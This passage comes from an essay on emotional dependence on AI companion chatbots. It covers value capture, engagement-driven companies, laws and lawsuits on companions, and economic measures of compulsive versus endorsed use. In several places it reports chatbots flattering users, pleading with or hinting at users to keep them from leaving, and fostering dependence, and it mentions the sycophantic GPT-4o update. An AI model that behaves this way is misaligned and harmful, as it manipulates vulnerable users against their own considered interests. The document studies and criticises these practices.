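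The objection still has some force, because users can often change a companion's manner as well as its biography just by asking. If Carol asked her companion to disagree with her more, and kept adjusting it until the disagreements were useful, she would be doing what Nguyen did with his climbing, which a Fitbit owner can't do with steps. The risk of capture is probably greatest for people who never change the default. Pat Pataranutaporn's warning about chatbots that never push back, in the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *Our Chatbot Friends and Lovers (with Pat Pataranutaporn)* (2026), applies most clearly to them.

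Another objection is that affection is not a metric. Nguyen concentrates on metrics because they are the starkest case, but he writes that they "are just a starting point" and that other forms of capture deserve study. Under his short definition, which doesn't refer to numbers, value capture occurs when a person or group adopts a value from outside as their own without adapting it to their particular context. Carol may well have done this.

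Nguyen's explanation of why capture happens relies more on numbers than his definition does. He argues that people trust figures too readily, and that a shared metric makes it easy to justify oneself to others. Neither point applies to Carol, who might struggle to justify her companion to anyone, but another part of the explanation does. Nguyen thinks that games are a relief from ordinary life because players know exactly what they are trying to do and how well they are doing, and that metrics offer the same relief. A companion's friendliness is similarly easy to recognise, since a kind reply arrives within seconds, whereas finding out whether an old friend is loyal can take years. The theory therefore explains Yusuf's case well and Carol's only in part.

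People also change their values through human friends, and that isn't usually called capture. Nguyen agrees that most values come from other people. A friend introduced him to jazz by telling him what thrilled her about live improvisation, and her account helped him appreciate the music. He suspects she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had loved jazz in exactly the way she did. Capture depends on whether the person goes on to adapt the value, not on whether it came from a human. If a companion got someone interested in haiku and they later developed their own tastes, that would not be capture. A group of human friends could capture someone who adopted their opinions about success and never questioned them.

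### Capture of a company

Nguyen's definition covers groups as well as individuals. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, with a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to climb the ranking, although a higher place brought no concrete reward. Nguyen has seen similar behavior in university departments, where colleagues agree that they care most about something like curiosity but then base their daily decisions on whatever clear numbers they have.

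The same thing could happen to a companion company. Suppose its founders want to make people less lonely. They can't measure loneliness directly, so they track daily users, session length and return rate, and gradually come to call any feature that raises those numbers a success. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) describe how information about users' values gets lost in this way. Their example is recommender systems, the software that selects what people see online. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric in the software, daily active users at the company and quarterly revenue in the market. Edelman and colleagues object that a record of people's choices mixes values with addictions and passing fads.

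Companion companies seem proud of how long people use their apps in one sitting. De Freitas and colleagues note that apps promise the benefits of a relationship while "many boast session lengths that rival gaming platforms".

Chasing engagement because it pays is not enough for capture, though. Staff who know that long sessions can be bad for people, but pursue them because investors want growth, are like the law school administrators. They have a bad incentive but may still have their old values. Staff who believe that anyone who comes back every day must be benefiting are better candidates for application capture. Outsiders would find it hard to tell apart companies with these two kinds of staff, since both would release the same features. If a company changed how it earns money, that might be enough to change the behaviour of staff who already had doubts, but the others would probably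 keep treating return visits as proof of benefit.

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update partly fits the pattern of value capture. The company gave good metrics more weight than its testers' unease, much as Nguyen's departments favor clear numbers over judgments that are harder to express. But OpenAI later admitted the mistake, and a company that had completely adopted its metrics as values would not have considered a release with good numbers a mistake. Since OpenAI changed its mind only after the release, however, this is weak evidence that it had kept its metrics under control.

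Nguyen uses another term, value swamping, for cases in which people help set the simplified target themselves. In a slightly fictionalised story from his own university, humanities staff wanted to protect their departments. He wanted to push for creativity and a wider range of intellectual interests, but the group settled on increasing the number of posts by 5% and the representation of people of colour by 20%, because it could track those figures for years. A companion company's staff might likewise agree on weekly return rate, a target they chose themselves but one that would leave out much of what they had hoped to achieve.

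A streak presents the company's daily return rate to the user as a personal achievement. When Yusuf leaves a party to protect his streak, he judges his evening by a number that mainly benefits the company. Nguyen says that value capture leads people to take "an institution's eye view" of themselves, which seems a fair description of Yusuf.

### Other ways to describe Carol

Adaptive preference could also explain how someone like Carol might change. Philosophers use the term for a preference that a person forms because their options are poor. Jon Elster's example is the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. If Carol's friends had moved away and she had then concluded that she never needed such friends, her preference would be adaptive. It would have begun with a loss, whereas value capture begins with a simplified value that someone else supplies. Since companions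 appeal most where community life has declined, as Muldoon and Parke observe, adaptive preferences may be more common than value capture.

Improving Carol's options might show which description fits. If the fox had a ladder, he would probably discover that he liked grapes. Suppose a kind but frank neighbour starts visiting Carol every week. If Carol warms to her, Carol's earlier indifference to friends was probably an adaptation to loneliness. If Carol finds the neighbour's frankness tiresome, capture is more likely. Many people would presumably have some of both reactions.

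Muldoon and Parke themselves charge that companies exploit loneliness, which a company can do whether or not its customers' values change. A company could exploit Piotr, whose values are intact, by selling him extra messages at one in the morning. Conversely, someone who built a companion at home from free software could come to share Carol's idea of friendship without any company profiting. Exploitation is also easier to investigate than capture, because it concerns prices, designs and business decisions rather than what a customer believed about friendship two years ago.

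A defender of Carol can say that she is an adult, she is happy, and her idea of friendship is her own business. Nguyen's argument gives this defence some support. He holds that tailored values are better because people's lives go better under them, and he follows Millgram in treating interest and enjoyment as signs that a value fits. Carol has both. She may even have tailored her idea of friendship. If her old friends were cruel to her and called it honesty, a patient companion could have taught her that she didn't have to put up with it, and her new standard would be an improvement.

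There are two reasons to be less sure. Carol's enjoyment is a poor guide to whether her new idea of friendship is working, because it comes mostly from the companion, which will be just as pleasant whatever happens to the rest of her life. If she needs someone to drive her to hospital in five years, she may have nobody to ask. She may also have stopped noticing what other people could offer. Nguyen explores this possibility in "Value Collapse", where he suggests that very explicit values discourage people from exploring because they make it easy to dismiss anything that doesn't fit. Carol's idea of friendship is less explicit than a score, but it could have a similar effect if it led her to dismiss every colleague who disagreed with her.

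These doubts are a reason to ask Carol about her sister, but they don't justify taking the companion away. Nobody else is well placed to say how much honesty she should want from her friends, and a researcher who overruled her would be imposing a ready-made value of their own. But respecting her choice doesn't settle whether the companion has been good for her. If the companion helped form the standard she judges it by, the company can't rely on her approval alone to show that it has.

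## What have lawmakers and courts done about emotional dependence?

Lawmakers have written many rules for AI companions since 2025, and several of the newest list emotional dependence as a harm to prevent. None defines dependence well enough for a company to test whether its chatbot causes it. Most of the rules focus on minors. The court cases have mainly concerned suicide, deception and privacy.

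Only some of these rules were in force by December 2026. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve US states with laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii already apply, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. China's national rules have applied since 15 July 2026. In May, the European Union had no specific law on companions, although its general laws on AI, online platforms and personal data might cover them, according to Negreiro and Anaç (2026) of the European Parliament's research service. The European Commission proposed a specific law in September, but the Parliament and the member governments have yet to adopt it.

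### Disclosure and breaks

The most common rule requires companies to tell people they are talking to an AI. All twelve state laws include it, some requiring disclosure at the start of a conversation and others repeatedly. Washington's law also requires companies to prevent their chatbots from claiming to be human to any user, while several other states require this only for minors. The EU's AI Act has a similar disclosure duty, which began on 2 August 2026 according to IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

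California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires break reminders for minors. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025, requires chatbots to remind users of any age every three hours that they are not talking to a human, but it doesn't require them to suggest a break.

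China's rules cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a guide to the final text by the law firm Latham & Watkins, Article 18 requires reminders when a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction. The company must show pop-ups saying that the content comes from an AI and, after every two hours of continuous use, remind the user how long they have been talking. It does not have to end the session. Minors, however, may use only a special mode with time limits.

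It is less clear whether Chinese companies must look for dependence. The Decoder's *China proposes rules to combat AI companion addiction* reported that an earlier draft would have required them to assess users' emotional states and levels of dependence. Latham & Watkins list no such general duty in the final version, but a company can't respond to signs of dependence without some way of noticing them. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, describes the rules as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress and "limit excessive use", which sounds stronger than a reminder every two hours.

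Few of the people who struggle will see these reminders. Piotr usually puts his phone down after an hour, and Denise may need only 20 minutes with ChatGPT to settle. Muldoon and Mullally's survey suggests that few young adults talk to a companion for more than an hour a day. Most attached users also seem to know that they are talking to an AI. A disclosure gives Piotr no new reason to go to sleep, though it might help a child who believes that a character is a real person.

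### Bans on features

New York has gone furthest in banning particular features. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also known as S9051B, bars companies from offering twelve "unsafe AI companion features" to anyone under 18. The governor signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers any generative AI with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which plainly includes ChatGPT. It exempts customer service bots and some other tools that can't discuss anything outside their purpose.

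Six of the features concern a bond with the user:

- stating or implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
- giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals;
- flattery or sycophancy;
- unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions;
- using personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago;
- any other design that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general identifies it in a regulation.

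Another two ban suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive or has human emotions, and deceiving minors about its being a machine. The remaining four ban content that promotes suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouragement to keep secrets or avoid help; sexually explicit material; and output that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails to keep users engaged.

The list therefore targets attachment more than compulsive use. If Hana were 16, the law would probably end her serial, because her character could no longer suggest that it was a living person. This matters because roleplayers were the largest group in Shen and colleagues' study of people who called themselves addicted. But the list doesn't clearly ban rewards for logging in every day, such as Yusuf's streak, or limit how long a teenager can talk. The ban on emotional appeals would stop a chatbot from telling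 a teenager who says goodbye that it exists only for them, but it might not stop the chatbot from hinting that there is one more thing to say, the tactic that kept people longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

Most of the other state laws use broader language. Tobey and colleagues report that all except those of New York and Rhode Island add duties to protect minors. Companies must generally take "reasonable measures" to prevent chatbots from using manipulative engagement techniques, such as offering points or rewards, and from fostering emotional dependency or manipulating children emotionally, such as by discouraging a child from seeking an adult's help. Yusuf's streak might be illegal in some of these states if he were a minor. An early version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards for users of all ages, but legislators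 removed that requirement before passing the bill.

Connecticut's law instead forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Since a language model can produce almost anything with enough prompting, a strict court might find that few chatbots pass. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill with a similar test because he feared it could amount to a ban on minors' use of chatbots.

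China's bans also protect adults. Article 8 forbids companies from catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependency or addiction, or damaging users' real relationships. Other articles forbid designing a service to replace real social interaction and offering minors virtual partners or family members. Under Article 19, a service must stop promptly when a user asks to exit and must not obstruct them by continuing the interaction. All five manipulative replies that De Freitas and colleagues tested, including the hint, seem to break this rule. Piotr, whose trouble starts when he says goodnight, would probably gain more from Article 19 than from New York's law, which doesn't protect adults.

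The proposed European KIDS Act judges a design by its effect. Article 14 would make companies avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). It would apply to general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. Companies could not switch a chatbot on automatically inside social networks, video platforms and games, or encourage minors to use it there. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Her statement goes further than Article 14, which does not ban emotional engagement.

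The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* would stop children under 15 from opening accounts on social networks and video platforms by themselves, but it sets no similar minimum age for chatbots. In *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, Galissaire (2026) asks whether this difference fits how children behave. She describes a survey in which 14% of French 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it.

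The Addictive Design Act, proposed in the US Congress, would also ban certain features for minors. IANS's *US Bill Targets Addictive AI Chatbots for Minors* (2026) lists typing bubbles, avatars, memory of earlier conversations, conversations longer than two hours, and requiring payment or further engagement to continue. Companies could pay up to $5,000 for each affected minor. Another bill in Congress, S. 4199, names compulsive use and emotional dependency as risks of typing bubbles, frequent notifications and unprompted messages. Notifications are a reasonable target because companies use them to bring people back. There is much less reason to think that typing bubbles cause dependence, since ordinary messaging apps have had them for years.

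The British government's plan mostly concerns sexual interaction. It would keep children away from features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction", according to the law firm CMS. Critics object that this may not cover general companion apps, where users create their own characters and become dependent on them. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* adds that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may fall outside the rule even though people use them for companionship. The government has said it will announce wider measures on chatbots.

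### What a chatbot must forget

Both New York's law and the KIDS Act restrict chatbot memory. According to Roeingh, the Commission reasons that memory lets a company collect sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns over time. Memory also makes a chatbot seem like someone who knows the user. But there is little evidence so far that it causes dependence. In Kirk and colleagues' trial of adults, memory made no difference to how likeable or engaging people found the chatbot.

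A chatbot that keeps no memory between sessions can also miss a warning. Suppose Maya, who is 15, tells a companion on Monday evening that she doesn't want to be alive. The chatbot gives her a crisis line number, as all twelve state laws would require. On Tuesday she opens a new session and asks for help with a letter thanking her best friend for everything. Given what she said on Monday, the letter might be a goodbye, and the chatbot should ask Maya whether she is safe. But it has no information about Monday unless the software gives it a note, and if the law forbids the note, it receives only a request for help with a letter.

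The KIDS Act would allow a company to reuse earlier information where safety requires it. This would cover Maya's explicit statement, because a program that scans for suicidal language could flag it on Monday and pass a warning to Tuesday's session. The exception works less well for indirect remarks, which often become alarming only alongside later ones. If Maya had said only that everybody would manage fine without her, the program might not have flagged it, and the company would have had no clear safety reason to reuse it.

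One answer is to keep the whole history but hide it from the companion. A separate program could read everything Maya has written and alert the companion when her messages, taken together, suggest a problem. The companion would be somewhat less compelling because it would not seem to remember her, but the company would still store and analyse a child's most private conversations. Lawmakers would have to choose between accepting that loss of privacy to prevent dependence and accepting that some warning signs will go unnoticed.

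New York's law has no safety exception. It forbids using information about a minor's "mental or physical health or well-being" from an earlier session, which includes Monday's message. The law expressly leaves in place an older state law that requires companies to respond to suicidal statements, so a court might read the two together and allow a warning. A company could also act on Monday, for example by alerting a parent, without having to remember anything on Tuesday. But a violation can cost $25,000, so a cautious company may delete the notes.

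The law lets a chatbot use what a minor told it up to 12 hours ago, but only within the same session. A teenager who wants the companion to remember her afternoon therefore has a reason to keep the conversation open. The law doesn't define when a session ends, so companies will have to decide until the attorney general issues rules.

### Duties to assess risk

Lawmakers don't know which features cause dependence, and companies may not know either. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, point out that chatbots often seem human even when nobody designed them to, because they learn from human language. A list of banned features can therefore miss traits that nobody chose. Roeingh similarly criticises Article 14 for not expressly addressing training, which is one source of warm and agreeable behaviour.

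A duty to assess risk avoids some of this problem, because the company has to examine what its chatbot does, whatever the cause. California's governor signed such a law in September 2026. It requires developers to assess a model's risks to children, show how they tried to remove them, and submit to an independent audit, according to the Associated Press in Levy (2026), *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The KIDS Act would require an assessment before release and monitoring afterwards, but would exempt micro and small companies from the monitoring. This exemption could matter, since a small company can run a companion app with many users.

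China already requires a company to send a safety assessment to the provincial internet regulator before it launches a companion service, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must cover training data, crisis handling, the number and ages of users, and how long they use the service. Hours of use are a poor guide to dependence, but regulators could at least compare them across companies, which currently publish very little.

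These duties are only as effective as the measurements they rely on. An assessment before launch can show that a chatbot flatters people or pleads with them to stay, but not easily how six months of use affects a teenager. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the effects of warmth changed noticeably within four weeks. A company that chooses its own measure can pick one that it passes. Independent audits make this harder, if auditors can measure dependence.

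### Lawsuits, fines and investigations

Families have brought the best-known cases. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Her complaint described his growing dependence on the app, but her claims included wrongful death, negligence, a defective product and deceptive practices. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. Because the cases ended without a trial, no court decided whether the app's design had made anyone dependent.

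The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that he died by suicide because of his conversations with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI built features to foster psychological dependency. Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of the New York law, cited Raine's death as a reason to regulate, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

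Both cases centre on a death, and dependence helps to explain how the alleged harm came about. Denise would find it much harder to sue over her panic when ChatGPT goes down, because she would first have to convince a court that she had suffered an injury.

Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026. Levy reports that they accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. An argument about dependence could support these claims, but the claims as reported don't require showing that anyone became dependent.

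In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing the risk that an app that tries to affect users' mood could harm children and emotionally fragile people. The €5 million fine it imposed on Replika's developer, Luka, in 2025 was for data protection failures. Luka had no proper legal basis for processing users' data, explained its practices inadequately and did not check ages.

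The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has come closer to investigating dependence. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement and how they measure and monitor harm to children and teenagers. The orders do not accuse the companies of breaking the law, but the information they gather could be valuable because the companies hold usage records that outside researchers rarely see. Advocacy groups had complained to the FTC in January 2025 that Replika used deceptive marketing and encouraged emotional dependence.

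General laws seem poorly suited to addressing emotional dependence. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report that law students prepared with the European consumer organisation BEUC, tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI and reviewed EU law on AI, data and unfair commercial practices. It found these laws promising but of limited practical use against designs that cause dependency. For example, the AI Act bans some manipulative practices, but it is unclear which companion app practices the ban covers.

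Who can bring a case also affects how much pressure a law puts on companies. SB 243 lets injured individuals sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An early version of New York's new law also let individuals sue, according to BillTrack50, but the final version leaves enforcement to the attorney general. The attorney general can also ask a court to make a company destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. China's fines reach only 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, even when a violation endangers lives, so the greater threat to a large company there is an order to stop offering the service.

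Fines and lawsuits have less effect on a bankrupt company. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, blaming high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) set an auction for 1 December and proposed selling its assets free of claims, as far as the law allows. People who discover a harm later may therefore recover little. Some teenagers also told the company's characters things they had told nobody else. State attorneys general asked the court to address minors' protection and privacy before the company sells its data, as Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports.

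### Objections to the rules

The fullest case against most of these laws is *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose accepts that suicides and other tragedies have shown that regulation is needed, but argues that legislators are repeating a moral panic over social media and relying on vague definitions of harm and an unsupported "addiction" narrative. Ambrose advises them not to regulate time limits, require age checks for everyone or scapegoat sycophancy.

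Ambrose is right that nobody has established chatbot addiction as a disorder. That is a good argument against laws that depend on a diagnosis, but most of these laws do not. A rule that a chatbot must let people leave when they say goodbye makes sense whether or not they are addicted. Sycophancy is also a poor example of a scapegoat, since Ibrahim and colleagues' randomised trial found that a sycophantic chatbot left people less satisfied with their dealings with other people. That trial tested adults, and there is much less evidence about children. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) calls the scientific evidence on minors limited, but notes documented emotional harms among both minors and adults.

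A second complaint is that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of laws that is costly to follow and protects children poorly. Tobey and colleagues partly support this, finding that the twelve laws differ in which chatbots they cover and what they require. But the laws also have much in common, including disclosure and crisis protocols, and Congress could replace them with one national law if it agreed on one. The differences may even be useful for a while, because researchers could compare teenagers in states with different rules, although the comparison would fail if companies applied the strictest rules everywhere.

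Age checks affect adults as well. New York's law treats every user as a possible minor until the company has checked their age by an approved method, so an adult who refuses the check gets the restricted chatbot. The Business Council of New York State objected to an earlier version of the bill for this reason in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. It also warned that students who can't afford a tutor would suffer most if companies withdrew educational tools. The law does require companies to offer at least one method that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous, and to delete the information immediately afterwards. These rules reduce the burden on adults, but someone who confides in a chatbot about an illness or an affair may not trust companies to follow them.

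Ambrose would instead let parents mark a child's account once on each device, which would then signal the child's age to apps. Adults would not need to go through an age check, but the system would protect only children whose parents set it up. The same is true of the parental controls Ambrose favours, which could include time limits and switches for rewards and notifications.

Adults can object on principle too. Walter is fond of his Replika, and nobody else is well placed to tell him that it is too warm. New York's law lets him have any companion he likes once he has proved his age, but China's ban on excessively catering to users limits his choice, and a cautious company might make its companion duller for everyone. Still, a law limited to minors doesn't help Piotr, or the 50-year-old man in Vasiliu's review whose work and sleep suffered. Rules that help adults carry out their own decisions,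 such as leaving or setting a limit, are the easiest to reconcile with their freedom.

Another objection is that the rules are too vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" in New York's law. For example, a chatbot that tells a student her essay has improved might be flattering her or giving accurate feedback. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called the New York bill the strongest children's AI safety bill in the country. His organisation helped to write it, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*.

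### Could a company test for what the laws forbid?

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it protects | How it treats dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force | Everyone, with more duties towards minors | Reminders to take a break, no definition |
| China's rules | In force | Everyone, with more duties towards minors and elderly people | Bans inducing it and requires reminders when signs appear |
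| New York's S9051B | In force from 1 January 2027 | Minors, and adults who have not passed an age check | Bans twelve features, no definition |
| Eight other states that add duties for minors from 2027 | Passed | Mainly minors | Usually "reasonable measures" against manipulation and dependency |
| California's risk and audit law | Signed in September 2026 | Children | Risk assessment and an independent audit |
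| KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposed | Minors | Bans design "likely to create emotional dependencies" |
| Addictive Design Act | Proposed | Minors | Bans listed features |

New York's list is the easiest to turn into tests because it mostly describes what a chatbot may not produce. A tester could tell a chatbot something personal, start a new session and see whether it brings the subject up. Testing for flattery would take more judgement, but researchers already have tests for sycophancy. However, a teenager could still become unable to settle without a chatbot that passes all twelve tests, and a chatbot that fails several might not harm anyone.

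Article 14, by contrast, names the outcome that matters, but a company would have to decide what counts as an emotional dependency. If affection is enough, Walter is dependent. If dependency requires distress when the chatbot is unavailable, Denise is dependent and Walter isn't. If it means being unable to cut down, only Piotr is dependent. Roeingh notes that the line between attachment and dependency is "anything but clear", and that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

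The word "likely" is just as hard to apply. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, about a quarter of people with a warm chatbot had the dependency profile, slightly more than with a cold one. This profile may not identify dependence, but if it does, the warm chatbot would pass easily if "likely" means that most users become dependent, and might fail if it means that the design makes dependence noticeably more common. The company would also need to know how long to run the test and which chatbot to use for comparison.

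China's text has similar gaps. Latham & Watkins give no criteria for excessive dependence, and two Chinese legal scholars, 董 and 汪 (2026), argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the rules' concepts still need better definitions. They also want lawmakers to consider users' mental condition as well as their age when deciding who is vulnerable. That might protect a depressed adult, but a company would first have to learn about the depression.

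Lawmakers have written more developed rules about suicide than about dependence. Hawaii's law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, and Oregon's requires clinical best practices for users who keep expressing it. Legislators could write these rules because clinicians had already developed and tested ways to assess suicide risk. Nobody has yet validated a measure of dependence on chatbots against clinicians' judgements, so a similar clause about dependence would have little to refer to.

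Of the rules so far, China's requirement that apps let people leave probably best combines a clear test with a link to compulsive use. A regulator could send each app a few hundred goodbye messages and count the replies that try to keep the user talking, much as De Freitas and colleagues did.

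## How can endorsed use be told apart from compulsive use?

The best available method is to ask people how much they would choose to use a product, compare that with how much they actually use it, and then give them a way to act on their choice. Economists have done this with social media and online games, but apparently nobody has done it with AI companions. The method fails with people like Carol, whose wishes may have changed along with her habits.

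### Why a longer session can mean more benefit or less

Hana talks for three hours and approves of it, while Piotr talks for one and doesn't, so time alone can't distinguish endorsed use from compulsive use. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that even a company that only wanted to make its users happy would have this problem. They compare the company to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl.

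Their model treats a user as two decision-makers. One acts on impulse and reacts only to the latest item, such as a post or a video. The other is deliberate, and only its benefit counts. For a companion, an item could be one exchange of messages. The model needs four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item while the deliberate self is still interested.
- W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
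- q is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate self would still gain from another.
- p is the chance that an item sets off the impulse to continue, which the researchers call moreishness.

The deliberate self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once it has had enough, the impulse adds another p/(1 − p). The average session length is therefore

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the average net benefit is

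S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If S would be negative, the user stays away.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so that Piotr wants five exchanges before bed. With no impulse to continue (p = 0), he has five and gets a benefit of 5. If the company changes the replies to strengthen that impulse to p = 0.8, he has nine exchanges and his benefit falls to 1. If the company instead makes the conversation worth having for longer, raising q to 8/9 and leaving p at zero, he also has nine exchanges, but his benefit rises to 9. The company would record the same session length in both cases.

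As p rose, the company would see Piotr's sessions grow steadily longer until p passed 5/6, when he would do better to stay away and would suddenly quit. This resembles his two deletions of the app, but the model doesn't explain why he reinstalled it, because its deliberate self correctly predicts its own behaviour and would know that the same thing would happen again. The model also leaves out habit, in which using the app today makes someone want it more tomorrow.

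### Paying people to stop, and letting them limit themselves

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured habit and people's mistakes about their future behaviour. It defines addiction as habit formation, in which use today increases demand tomorrow, combined with self-control problems, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance. This is an economic definition, not a diagnosis, but self-control problems in this sense are close to compulsive use.

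The experiment ran from March to July 2020. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use. Participants installed an app that checked every five seconds which app was on the screen. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for 153 minutes a day. They randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other, so some people received both.

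In the first treatment, the researchers offered a quarter of participants a bonus of $50 for each hour by which they cut their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. That is about $2.50 for every hour given up. While the bonus lasted, these people used the six apps for 56 minutes a day less than the others, a fall of 39%. They still used them for 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. This lasting difference is evidence of habit but not of poor self-control, because someone who was content with their use might also take the money and then find that the habit had weakened.

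The second treatment tested self-control. The researchers let 60% of participants set a daily time limit for each app, and any change took effect the next day. When people reached a limit, some could not extend it that day, and others could after a delay of up to 20 minutes. Nobody received money for setting a limit, but 78% still had limits in the final weeks that were tight enough to restrict their earlier use. Over 12 weeks, the treatment reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People who trust their future choices have no reason to restrict them, so choosing these limits is evidence of self-control problems.

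Each treatment picks out one of the two causes:

| What drives the person's use | After the payments stop | When offered limits |
|---|---|---|
| Habit only | Use stays lower for a while | Sets no limit that would matter |
| Poor self-control only | Use returns at once to its old level | Sets limits and uses less |
| Both | Use stays lower for a while | Sets limits and uses less |
| Neither | Use returns at once to its old level | Sets no limit that would matter |

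People who don't know that they have poor self-control will not set limits either. To check for this, the researchers asked participants to predict their own use and paid them for accuracy. People without the bonus or limits underestimated their use by about six minutes a day, or 4%, even though each survey had just shown them their recent average. Most of them therefore seem to have understood themselves fairly well.

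The paper's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of use of these apps. This comes from a calculation, because the limits themselves reduced use by much less. In the first three weeks they cut it by 24.3 minutes a day. But using an app less today also weakens the habit, which reduces use later. The researchers' estimates imply that each minute of regular daily use adds about 0.49 minutes to itself through habit. If D is the total reduction in the long run, then

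D = 24.3 + 0.49D,

so D is about 48 minutes, which is 31% of 153.

This calculation predicts that the effect of the limits will grow as people's habits weaken. In the experiment it shrank slightly, perhaps because people became less motivated. Roughly half of the phone time people saved with the limits went to other apps. The true share could be higher, though, because the calculation assumes that the limits removed every self-control problem, which they surely did not. The participants were all volunteers, and the study took place early in the pandemic. The 31% is a rough estimate for six apps, and the figure for companions could be much higher or lower.

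### Who wants a limit?

A simpler method is to offer people limits and count how many use them. Acland and Chow (2018) did this with players of an online game in *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*. About 25% used the limits, and they tended to be people who had already been playing longer and more often. Offering limits made sessions 2.8% shorter and 6.1% less frequent, but people kept playing the game for 5.5% more weeks. Acland and Chow suggest that the limits may have made the game more rewarding. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people similarly have less reason to quit a product they can put down.

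Allcott and colleagues' surveys led people through setting limits and encouraged them to choose limits that matched their ideal use, so the difference between 25% and 78% doesn't show that social media is three times as hard to resist as a game. Before the experiment, only 5% of their sample had used an app to limit their phone use. If a companion app hid its limits in a settings menu, almost nobody might use them, but this would not show that its users were content.

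People also misjudge whether they need a limit. Ek and Samahita (2023) found that more people underestimated their need than overestimated it. Some people may also accept a limit to please the researchers. Allcott and colleagues think this is unlikely in their study, because people kept their limits for weeks and those who set tighter ones tended to report more signs of addiction.

### The unendorsed share

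Allcott and colleagues also asked people directly about their smartphone use over the past three weeks. Of those who answered, 42% said they had used their phone the right amount and 0.5% said too little. The rest said they had used it too much, and on average they would ideally have cut their use by 34%. The average ideal cut across everyone was about 20%.

The same question would give a simple measure for companions:

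unendorsed share = (actual time − ideal time) / actual time.

Ines, another invented user, talks to a companion for 120 minutes a day and would like to talk for 80. Her unendorsed share is (120 − 80)/120, or about 33%. Piotr wants to talk for ten minutes but often talks for an hour, and on those days his share is about 83%. Hana talks for longer than either of them, but her share is zero because she talks no longer than she would like to.

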